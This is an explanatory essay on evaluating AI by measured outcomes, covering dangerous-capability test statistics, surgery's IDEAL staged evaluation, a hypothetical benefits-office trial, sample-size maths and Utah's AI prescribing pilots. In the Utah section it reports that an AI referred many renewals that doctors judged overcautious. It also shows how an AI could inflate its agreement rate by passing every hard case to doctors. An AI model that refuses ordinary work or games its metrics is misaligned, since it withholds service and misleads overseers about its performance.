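AI's many uses also make false successes more likely. The same guidelines give the example of a study that measures 12 outcomes in four subgroups, which makes 48 tests. If AI had no effect on any of the outcomes and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 91 per cent. A company that tries AI in 48 departments and publicises the one where it seemed to work has the same problem.

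### Evidence of danger and evidence of benefit

Researchers learned from death counts that keyhole surgery was harming women with cervical cancer. Nobody can responsibly wait for death counts from an engineered pandemic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that if AI's abilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

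A demonstration of danger deserves more weight than a demonstration of benefit. One success proves that a model can do something, and if it can do something dangerous, an attacker may be able to try many times and need to succeed only once. A benefit has to appear in ordinary use, and a company can usually find one impressive case even if its product doesn't help most people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar contrast between ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, and safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do.

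The consequences of a mistake differ too. Delaying a harmless model by three months deprives people of its benefits for that time, but a developer can't undo the harm if it releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Surgeons already accept a mild form of this reasoning, as when the cervical cancer trial's safety committee recommended a pause before further follow-up had confirmed the extra deaths.

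A demonstration that an AI model is dangerous is often weaker evidence than it looks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose one model in 20 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and such models pass a written test 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that harmless models pass it 40 per cent of the time, because answering questions is easier than laboratory work. A pass would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 to about 11 per cent, and a fail would lower it to about 0.4 per cent.

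On these figures, a model that passes is still probably harmless, as the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial might suggest. But an 11 per cent chance of a catastrophe is a good reason to keep the model's safety filters on and test it further.

A fail is reassuring only if the testers were good at drawing out what the model can do. If dangerous models passed 60 per cent of the time, a fail would leave a 3.4 per cent risk that the model is dangerous, about eight times as high. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities and keeping a safety margin.

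That advice could justify almost unlimited caution, because a lower bound never rules out a higher value. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous ability is hidden in them. It also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current tests for chemical and biological weapons overestimate or underestimate the risk.

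Alarming results can also come from a badly designed test. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partly repeated the study on five leading models and attributed much of the failure to the study's exam-style format. If people had stopped asking chatbots about symptoms because of the first study, some might have delayed getting help.

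Policymakers disagree about the burden of proof for AI safety. Miotti and Wasil, cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. But the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe, so a strict version of the rule would block every advanced model for now. Supporters may accept that for models with the most dangerous abilities, but it would be hard to justify for a program that summarises patients' notes.

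### The cost of waiting

While researchers wait for results, people go without a tool that may work. *Our Penicillin Moment*, an essay on medical AI, makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It cites estimates that the world needs six million more doctors and that poor access to good medical care causes more than eight million deaths a year. The essay argues that if AI can supply expert judgement cheaply, waiting to use it harms patients.

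The essay opens with Anne Miller, who was dying of an infection in 1942 when her doctor gave her penicillin. Her one case was strong evidence because her fever fell overnight and the doctor knew what would have happened without the drug. Most patients at a primary care clinic get better anyway, and in Nairobi better clinical decisions did not clearly improve their recovery. Many of the eight million also die for lack of drugs, nurses or operating rooms, which a chatbot can't supply. Lack of interest, not trials, delayed penicillin for a decade after 1929, and as the essay acknowledges, doctors tested the drug before factories produced it on a large scale.

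In *Stop worrying, and let A.I. help save your life* (The New York Times, 2026), the physician Bob Wachter warns against holding AI to a far higher standard than doctors hold themselves: "A.I. doesn't have to be perfect to be better." In his view, AI should be compared with the care that people actually get, which for some is none. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, similarly asks why patients should wait because of speculation. Wachter still wants rules to ensure that AI for diagnosis and psychotherapy is accurate and effective, according to the passage quoted in Up@dawn 2.0 (2026).

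In an interview for Tradeoffs' *We can't afford all these humans* (2026), Wachter recommended starting with low-stakes tools such as software that writes up consultations. One study found that such software cut doctors' documentation time by only 5 to 10 per cent, but doctors like it, and a mistake is less likely to destroy trust in the AI tools that follow.

Self-driving cars provide the best case for deploying AI quickly, because the argument rests on outcomes. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed data on nearly 100 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars in four American cities. The cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had on the same roads, according to the extract in *Driverless driving is much safer* (2025). More than 39,000 Americans die on the roads each year. Researchers stop a medical trial early when the benefit is overwhelming,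 and Slotkin argues in a passage quoted in NextDraft's *A Bum Steer* that the same principle requires a rapid expansion of driverless cars.

This was not a randomised trial, and the data are more informative about injuries than deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about one death in 100 million miles. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* concedes that Waymo is still testing its cars on highways and in snow, and would limit expansion to vehicles with a proven record. Doctors who signed a public letter in May 2026 also asked for standard crash reporting by all companies, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). These writers want faster adoption because they think the outcome data already exist, not because of a demonstration.

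Those who want to go slower point out that deploying AI can also do harm. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that spending on AI that doesn't help patients takes money from care that would. It adds that a hospital that can't say when it would switch a system off hasn't thought enough about safety. A panel of clinicians and policy experts described in Medical Economics' *JAMA* warned that, without standards for testing and oversight, AI could widen inequities and create new dangers.

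Surgery provides the strongest argument for measuring outcomes before a tool is widely adopted. For more than a decade, surgeons gave women with cervical cancer a keyhole operation that was quicker to recover from than open surgery but, in a trial, led to about one extra death for every 18 women. Early adoption can also make outcomes impossible to test, because patients and programmers who already like a tool refuse to go without it.

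How long to wait depends on how likely the tool is to work, how long a trial takes, and how soon anyone would notice harm. Suppose a tool would prevent 100 deaths a year if it works and cause 100 a year if it doesn't, and hospitals would use it for ten years. If a two-year trial would show which, using the tool immediately saves more lives on average only if the chance that it works is above 83 per cent. With a six-month trial, that threshold rises to 95 per cent, because a shorter trial delays the benefit less. If hospitals would notice the harm and stop after two years without a trial, the threshold for skipping the two-year trial falls to 50 per cent.

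Self-driving cars are close to that last case, because police and insurers record serious crashes soon after they happen. But when a patient gets worse after following a chatbot's bad advice, the illness may seem to be the cause, as it did for the women whose cancer returned after keyhole surgery.

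## How could AI be judged by its outcomes?

Surgeons already have a method for testing new operations in stages, though researchers published it nine years after the da Vinci went on sale. Much of it would work for AI. An organisation can state in advance what result it wants, choose at random who gets the tool first, and give the data to people with no stake in the answer. A few hundred cases are enough to detect a large change in a common error, but detecting a rare harm takes thousands.

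### What surgery built after the fact

The method is called IDEAL, for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. The Balliol Collaboration, a group working on how to evaluate surgery, proposed it in 2009. According to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, the group accepted that it might never change how surgeons innovate, so it adapted the research methods to what surgeons already did.

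Stage 0 covers laboratory and animal tests. In stage 1 (idea), a surgeon tries the operation on the first few patients to learn whether it works at all. The surgeon should tell the hospital beforehand and report the result in an open register, even if the operation failed. In stage 2a (development), a few surgeons treat a small group of selected patients and adjust the technique until it is stable. Before recruiting anyone, they should register a plan that states which patients qualify and which outcomes they will measure.

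Stage 2b (exploration) involves more hospitals and a wider range of patients. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describes how surgeons use this stage to agree on which patients the operation suits and to try out a small randomised trial. They also track how their results change with practice. Stage 3 (assessment) is usually a full randomised trial against the standard treatment. *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* lists three things that can spoil such a trial: what counts as the operation, who performs it, and what patients and surgeons prefer. In stage 4 (long-term study), hospitals keep a registry to catch late or rare harms.

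With robotic prostatectomy, American surgeons went almost straight from the early stages to general use, years before the Brisbane trial reported.

An international group adapted the method to robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and Khan, 2024). One of its leaders, Pedro Ramirez, had also led the LACC trial of cervical cancer surgery. The group kept the stages but considered the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system at each one. This brings in questions that a trial of patients alone would miss. For example, according to Medical Xpress' *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots*, the group wants researchers to check the claim that robots are more comfortable for surgeons. The group also doubts that current methods can keep up with robots that use AI or act more independently.

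Publishing a good method does not make people use it. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* acknowledges that surgeons have not applied IDEAL widely. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that only Intuitive's robots had been through every stage, after more than twenty years on the market, while most others had reached stage 2b at best. The review attributes this partly to the fact that new machines cannot yet have long-term results. It also cites IDEAL's chair, Peter McCulloch, who thinks competition between makers can speed up adoption before anyone has finished the evaluation.

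### Early tests of AI with real users

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first tests of an AI system that advises people on real cases. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped write it. It concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers have to describe who will use the system, how it fits into those users' work, and what they do now without it.

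"Human factors" means how people behave with the tool. A small early study can show that people are not acting on the tool's advice, as happened at first in Nairobi, before researchers waste months on a large trial. Two related guidelines apply later, SPIRIT-AI to the plan for a trial of AI and CONSORT-AI to the report of its results. All three guidelines cover only what researchers should write down, so a study can follow them fully and still show that the tool is useless.

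*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, combines the two methods. Developers first test a robot's AI by itself and in simulators, then try it on the first patients and report the results using DECIDE-AI. Larger studies at several hospitals follow.

The stages need one change for AI, because the amount of data used to train a system is a poor sign of how well it has been tested. *From scanner to scalpel* notes that developers may have trained an algorithm on millions of old records without ever trying it in live use. The paper includes a "silent" test, in which the AI processes live cases but nobody acts on its answers. This test is cheap, cannot hurt anyone, and would expose a system that fails on current patients, but it cannot show whether people will follow the AI's advice.

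### Paying on condition that data are collected

Someone has to make hospitals collect the data, and an insurer is well placed to do it. Sheetz and colleagues, who traced the robot's spread in Michigan, suggested that US health agencies consider covering robotic surgery "with provisions for evidence development". Medicare had already used such provisions to create registries of patients who received new and unproven treatments. One registry was for carotid stents, small tubes that hold open an artery in the neck.

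The hospital would get its money, and in return it would send details of each operation to a shared registry. Many researchers could then compare methods using the same records. Hospitals would benefit too, because they decide which surgeons may use the robot and often have little evidence on which to base that decision.

A registry alone would still have selection bias. For operations where the robot's value is unclear, such as groin hernia repair, an insurer could pay the extra cost only for patients in a randomised trial. The threat to stop paying also has to be believable, and it becomes less believable once hundreds of hospitals own the machine.

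Public bodies that buy AI could use the same approach. A state might hold back a fifth of a developer's fee until it receives complete records of how the system performed. It should then pay the rest whether the results are good or bad, since a bonus for good results would give everyone a reason to make the figures look better than they are.

### A trial in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits agency with 40 offices decides 200,000 claims a year and gets one in ten wrong. A developer offers an AI assistant that reads an applicant's documents and drafts a decision for the caseworker to accept or change. In a demonstration, the assistant drafts correct decisions on ten difficult claims.

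The agency first writes down the outcome it cares about, which is the share of applicants who get the wrong decision or the wrong amount. Experienced auditors will measure this by re-examining a random sample of claims, without knowing which caseworkers had the assistant. Those caseworkers will be compared with others who do the job as they do now. If the assistant comes with a day's training in the benefit rules, the other caseworkers should get the same training, because otherwise the training might explain the whole improvement.

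Next, the agency picks 20 offices by lot to get the assistant in January. The other 20 get it in July. This staggered rollout works as a randomised trial for six months. Randomising individual claims instead of offices would need fewer claims, but caseworkers might learn something from the assistant on one claim and use it on another that is meant to be handled without it. The agency could also add ten offices every two months. The analysis would then have to allow for changes over time, such as a new benefit rule in May, because more offices would have the assistant later in the year.

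For every claim, the system records which version of the model the caseworker used and what instructions the model had. If the developer replaces the model in April, the agency needs this record to either keep the old version until June or analyse the two versions separately. The agency also reports the first month separately because caseworkers are still learning.

The auditors count wrong refusals separately from overpayments, because a family that wrongly gets nothing may be unable to pay the rent. They also check whether particular groups, such as applicants who write poor English, do worse. Costs include the licence, training, caseworkers' time and appeals. In *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn against charging a robot's whole price to one kind of operation when surgeons use it for several. An agency should likewise spread its set-up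 costs over every claim the assistant handles. If costs come to $2 a claim and errors fall from 10 to 5 per cent, each error avoided costs $40.

The developer should not control the analysis, because payments and redactions have often complicated the evidence on robots and AI. A university team that takes no money from the developer could receive the data with names removed. Its contract, signed before anyone knows the result, should give it the right to publish. The developer could correct factual errors but not delete findings.

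Finally, the agency decides what would make it stop. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants are now wrongly refused. If the assistant made no difference, auditors would expect 10 wrong refusals in the first 500 claims they check from offices that use it. The agency might agree to pause if they find 20 or more. If errors were independent, this rule would raise a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. It would detect a rise in wrong refusals to 5 per cent about 87 per cent of the time, but a rise to 3 per cent only about one time in eight, so the auditors have to keep checking even if the early figures look fine. Because a harmless tool can still waste money, the agency might also cancel the July expansion unless errors have fallen by at least three percentage points.

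### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases depends on how common the error is and how large a change one hopes to detect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (80 per cent power), and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ is the error rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number needed in each group is approximately:

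n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the two chances just mentioned. For a fall from 10 to 5 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430.

| Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

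Every row shows errors falling by half, but the rarer the error, the more cases it takes to see the difference.

The benefits agency needs more than 430 claims per group because it randomises whole offices. Claims from one office resemble each other, perhaps because the same manager trained everyone there, so 50 claims from one office provide less information than 50 from different offices. To adjust for this, the agency multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per office and r measures how alike they are. With 50 claims per office and an r of 0.02, the sample needs to double to about 850 per group. Auditing 50 claims in each of the 40 offices gives 1,000 per group, which is enough.

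A different calculation applies when no one has seen harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 100 cases without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 3,000 cases it could be as high as about 0.1 per cent.

### Utah's acne pilot

A state-approved pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 is testing AI in stages on real patients. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that adults pay Nolla Health $4.99 a month, answer health questions and photograph their faces. The AI then recommends a treatment. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a doctor.

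ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or case referred to a doctor | None stated |

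Nolla can move up a stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, has no serious adverse events and gets written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a serious event would pause automatic prescribing and bring back full review by doctors. The state has therefore decided in advance what would halt the pilot and published it, which hospitals rarely did when they bought surgical robots. The signed agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm to patients and lets state-vetted auditors see patient-level data with names removed.

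The pilot mainly measures whether doctors agree with the AI. Agreement is a surrogate for the outcome patients want, clearer skin without side effects. Patients do have weekly check-ins, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the monthly reports include "any outcomes they've observed". The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also asks companies for an annual report on benefits such as better access to care. But it does not require a comparison group, and acne often gets better or worse for no obvious reason. If 60 per cent of Nolla's patients improve, nobody will know how many would have improved with a doctor.

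Results from an earlier Utah pilot show how hard it is to interpret doctors' agreement with an AI. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI system handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information for the other 65. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious, but the state considered that caution appropriate for a new system.

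Whether 91 per cent agreement is good depends on how often two doctors would agree with each other. Utah now sensibly expects companies to publish that rate alongside the AI's. The agreement rate could also miss errors, because the doctors judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal and be counted as agreeing.

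The acne pilot is also small. If the agreement test uses one prescription from each of the first 100 patients, an AI that doctors would agree with 92 per cent of the time in the long run has an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent. With 500 prescriptions, that chance falls below 1 per cent. If none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, a true rate of up to 0.6 per cent would still be plausible. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among 500 patients, but if 100,000 people later used the app, about 100 would suffer it.

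The state seems to have recognised this problem in Doctronic's case. It originally let the AI move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 within each group of medicines. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have lightened review after about 25 prescriptions in each, too few to rule out a harm affecting one patient in ten.

A trial of 500 patients could show much more about benefit if Nolla randomly assigned half of them to the AI and half to a video appointment with a doctor. The patients already photograph their faces, so dermatologists could grade the pictures after three months without knowing whether the AI or a doctor had prescribed the treatment. If the AI and doctors were equally effective, with half of patients doing well in each group, a trial of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the AI was no more than about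 12 or 13 percentage points worse. That margin is wide, but the trial would measure the condition of patients' skin rather than doctors' opinions of the prescriptions.

Critics have mostly objected that Utah lets companies deploy AI before studying how well it performs. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, describes an approach in which companies set their own benchmarks and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". The claim about benchmarks is too strong, because companies can only propose them and the state has to approve them. The claim about deployment has more support. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

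In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still checking every renewal. That is a fair answer about safety in the first phase, but researchers could also have measured outcomes during that phase, when patients were best protected. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the law professor Michelle Mello thought the Doctronic pilot deserved serious consideration but saw no plans for an independent evaluation. Utah says that outside auditors and academic health organisations now review decision logs from its pilots, and that third parties will vet new proposals.

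### Cost, delay and gaming

Measuring outcomes costs less than many buyers might expect. If an auditor needs half an hour to re-examine a claim, checking the benefits agency's 2,000 claims takes 1,000 hours, or $50,000 at $50 an hour. The assistant costs $400,000 a year at $2 a claim. Spending an eighth of that to learn whether it works seems reasonable. A small charity that pays $20 a month for a chatbot to draft newsletters doesn't need such an audit, and a clinic too small to run its own trial could join with others.

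A staggered rollout also causes little delay if the organisation could not have trained everyone at once. AI's fast pace is a harder problem, because the developer may replace the model before the trial ends. Zhang and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, which combine earlier results with new ones as they arrive. If the first version halved errors in 2,000 claims, the agency could use that result as its starting estimate for the second version and update the estimate with each month's audits. This works only if the versions are similar enough, so a new model that makes decisions very differently should go back to a silent test.

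People may also game whatever the organisation measures. If caseworkers know that only wrong refusals count against them, they can approve everyone, which is why the auditors count overpayments too. The auditors should also choose which claims to audit after the caseworkers have decided them, so that nobody can take special care over those claims.

An agreement rate is easy to improve without making the AI any better. Suppose doctors agree with the AI on 98 per cent of easy cases and 80 per cent of hard ones, and 30 per cent of cases are hard. Overall agreement is then 92.6 per cent. If the AI passes every hard case to a doctor, agreement rises to 98 per cent. That may well make patients safer, but it does not mean the AI has improved. Utah's companies have to report how often they refer cases as well as how often doctors agree, so the state can see when this happens.

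Some important outcomes are hard to count. A benefits applicant may want to feel that someone listened, and a caseworker who relies on the AI assistant for three years may forget the rules. An agency can ask a random sample of applicants how the office treated them, and can have caseworkers decide a few test claims each year without the assistant. Neither measure is very precise. For harms that appear late, the best tool is probably a permanent record that links each decision to what happened afterwards, such as an appeal or an eviction, much as cancer registries link surgery to later outcomes.
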